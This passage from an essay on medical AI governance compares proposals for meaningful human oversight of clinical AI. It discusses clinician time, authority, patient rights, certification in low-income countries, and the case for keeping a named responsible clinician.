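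They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label "meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified. A hospital could abuse this label as easily as vendors abuse "human in the loop" for humanwashing. The tracking and tracing conditions make such abuse easier to expose, but only if someone applies them.

### Four conditions or five requirements?

Two proposals from 2026 turn the idea into demands a hospital could act on. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, sets out four conditions for effective human judgement. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The hospital should build in these conditions from the system's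 purchase until its withdrawal, without relying on individual vigilance.

The radiologist in the missed-nodule case had the authority and a practical way to change the report, but had too little time and perhaps too little knowledge of the software's errors. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, describes the time condition as "cognitive space", which suggests that minutes alone may not be enough. A radiologist who has ten minutes for a scan but takes three phone calls in that time may still not be able to think about it properly.

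The other proposal, in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, builds on the work of the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino. He saw medicine as a moral practice that serves the good of a sick person, who depends on the clinician's promise to help. A clinician has to ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think that AI can help with the first two questions, but that the third needs practical wisdom because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances. They propose five requirements to protect the clinician's judgement on that question.

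| Requirement | What it asks for | In the missed-nodule case |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | Clinicians can set the AI's output aside | The radiologist decides what the scan shows, whatever the draft says |
| Prohibition of forced automation | Disagreeing is as easy as agreeing | The screen doesn't jump to the next scan when the radiologist accepts a draft |
| Traceability and explainability | Clinicians understand the tool's limits and can reconstruct its part in a decision | The radiologist knows which nodules the software tends to miss |
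| Transparency towards patients | Patients know when and how AI takes part | The woman learns that software drafted her report |
| Retaining clinical authority | Clinicians choose among the tools the hospital provides | The radiologist can read the scan without a draft |

Van de Sande and colleagues mainly want clinicians to be able to prevent errors, while Omeljančiuk and colleagues want the decision to suit the patient. The radiologist's problem becomes clear sooner with the four conditions, because time is one of them. Under the five requirements, lack of time matters indirectly, for example when a clinician accepts an AI-written note only because checking it would take longer.

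Prohibiting forced automation would have helped the endocrinologist in the thyroid case, who had to do more paperwork to reject the AI's flag than to accept it. The hospital could ask clinicians for a short reason whether they accept or reject a flag, so that agreeing no longer saves them effort.

Giving clinical judgement priority is harder to defend as a general rule. In the melanoma experiment, the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's own because clinicians overruled it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that a tool's accuracy gives clinicians a duty to use it but not to defer to it, and that ignoring an accurate tool without justification would be a professional failure.

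The reply works well for treatment. An accurate prediction of stroke risk can't settle whether a frail patient who fears bleeding should take a blood thinner. The reply works less well for detection, because whether a scan shows a nodule doesn't depend on the patient's values. If the software were much better than radiologists at finding nodules, the hospital could let a radiologist reject the software's finding only if a second reader agreed. The radiologist's practical wisdom would matter more in deciding what to do about the nodule.

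These proposals also give patients different rights. Yu wants patients to be able to question an AI-supported recommendation, get a human review and, where the law and their condition allow, decline the AI's involvement. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not include a right to limit the clinician's choice of diagnostic tools. If the 61-year-old woman had asked for a scan without AI, Yu would have wanted the hospital to offer one if it reasonably could, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues would have left the choice to the radiologist.

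Omeljančiuk and colleagues have the better case if refusing the tool would clearly worsen the patient's care and the hospital would still be responsible for the result. Yu's position is stronger where a reading without AI is about as good. But it requires the hospital to still have someone who can do that reading, and Yu acknowledges that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative.

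### What if there is no expert to review anything?

All these improvements depend on a suitable clinician being available. In rural Nigeria, health workers have used an app called Ubenwa to detect oxygen deprivation at birth when no medical expert was present. In India, software detects malaria in remote areas that lack specialists to examine samples. Requiring an expert to approve each result would keep such tools out of the places that need them most. Abulibdeh and colleagues likewise say that oversight requiring continuous human availability is unrealistic in many poorer countries and may create risk.

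Where no clinician is present to oversee medical AI, the state could take over oversight by testing and certifying software before anyone uses it. A public body could examine the evidence once for everyone. One legal basis would be the human right to science, which entitles people to benefit from scientific progress. On this view, governments have to make useful medical AI accessible, ensure that it is safe, and provide remedies when it causes harm.

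Many states are not ready to do this. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* reports that Ghana has the only regulator in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviews medical AI. No national authority in the region has reached the level at which the World Health Organization (WHO) considers a country's regulation of medical devices reliable. People interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* said that regulators and developers often lacked training in AI ethics and governance, and that institutions mostly reacted to problems as they arose.

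An international body could do some of the testing. WHO already assesses medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests through its prequalification programme, which could expand to cover AI. However, a tool that passes a central test may still work badly in a particular district. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* reports that more than 60 percent of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries rely on data from rich countries, and that locally trained models predict 25 to 30 percent better. A certificate would therefore need to specify where the tool works and require checks once it is in use.

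Even perfect certification describes how a tool performs across a group of patients. If a certified tool detects 95 percent of malaria infections, it will miss about 50 of every 1,000 infected people who use it. A regulator may reasonably accept this if existing care would miss 200, but the certificate can't show which 50 people are still in danger. Certification is also no substitute for noticing that the blood on a slide was smeared too thickly, asking a mother about her child's other symptoms, or explaining to her why the test was wrong.

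Whether certification could amount to meaningful human control depends on the version of the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to the reasons of legislators and policymakers, so strict certification could help satisfy the tracking condition. For medicine, however, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want physicians to hold control. They say that tracing responsibility to lawmakers isn't enough, because lawmakers can't account for the duties that arise between a clinician and a patient.

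A clinic without a physician can't meet that demand, but it may have a nurse or community health worker who can do part of the job. A health worker who can't read a blood slide may still notice that a child with a negative result is getting worse, repeat the test and phone the district hospital. *Beyond the Algorithm*, which discusses care in Africa, argues that practitioners should remain able to question and override AI using what they know about the patient's circumstances. The state could certify the malaria tool on condition that every clinic using it has someone with clear instructions for questioning and overriding its results. Clinics could meet this condition much more easily than a requirement that an expert approve every result, and it would protect the child better than certification alone.

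### Why keep a named clinician?

One defence of keeping a clinician in the loop is that patients need someone who can answer them. Most of these criticisms don't apply to it because it doesn't depend on the clinician catching errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3 percent of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. The survey shows what patients want, but it doesn't show that oversight makes them safer.

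According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, such an answer should let patients find out who is responsible for an important AI-assisted decision, have a human reconsider it, understand the reasons for the result, and obtain correction or remedy if it caused avoidable harm. A committee or a vendor could provide some of this. But patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement, as Bar-Ilan University notes in presenting a forthcoming article on AI regulation. A woman just diagnosed with a tumour would find it hard to work out whether to contact the vendor, the hospital's AI committee or a regulator.

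Critics can reply that a hospital could appoint someone to answer to patients without making that person approve every output. This is a good reply to hospitals that require a signature on 200 drafts in an afternoon. But the person appointed needs enough medical knowledge to explain the decision and enough authority to reopen it, or they can only announce what the computer decided. If a patient's sight is deteriorating after the retinal software cleared them, they need a clinician who can arrange an examination now, even if no clinician approved the original result.

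Removing clinicians from the loop before anyone else has taken over their responsibilities is also risky. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, found that none of the studies it covered evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. Committees, community bodies and new liability rules may serve patients better than an overworked clinician does, but researchers have not yet shown this.

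A hospital that accepts this argument may use the clinician's presence as an excuse to put off everything else. If it keeps a named radiologist so that patients have someone to turn to, it should give that radiologist time to speak to them and the power to order a fresh reading. Otherwise the radiologist named on the report will be unable to help the woman with the missed nodule.
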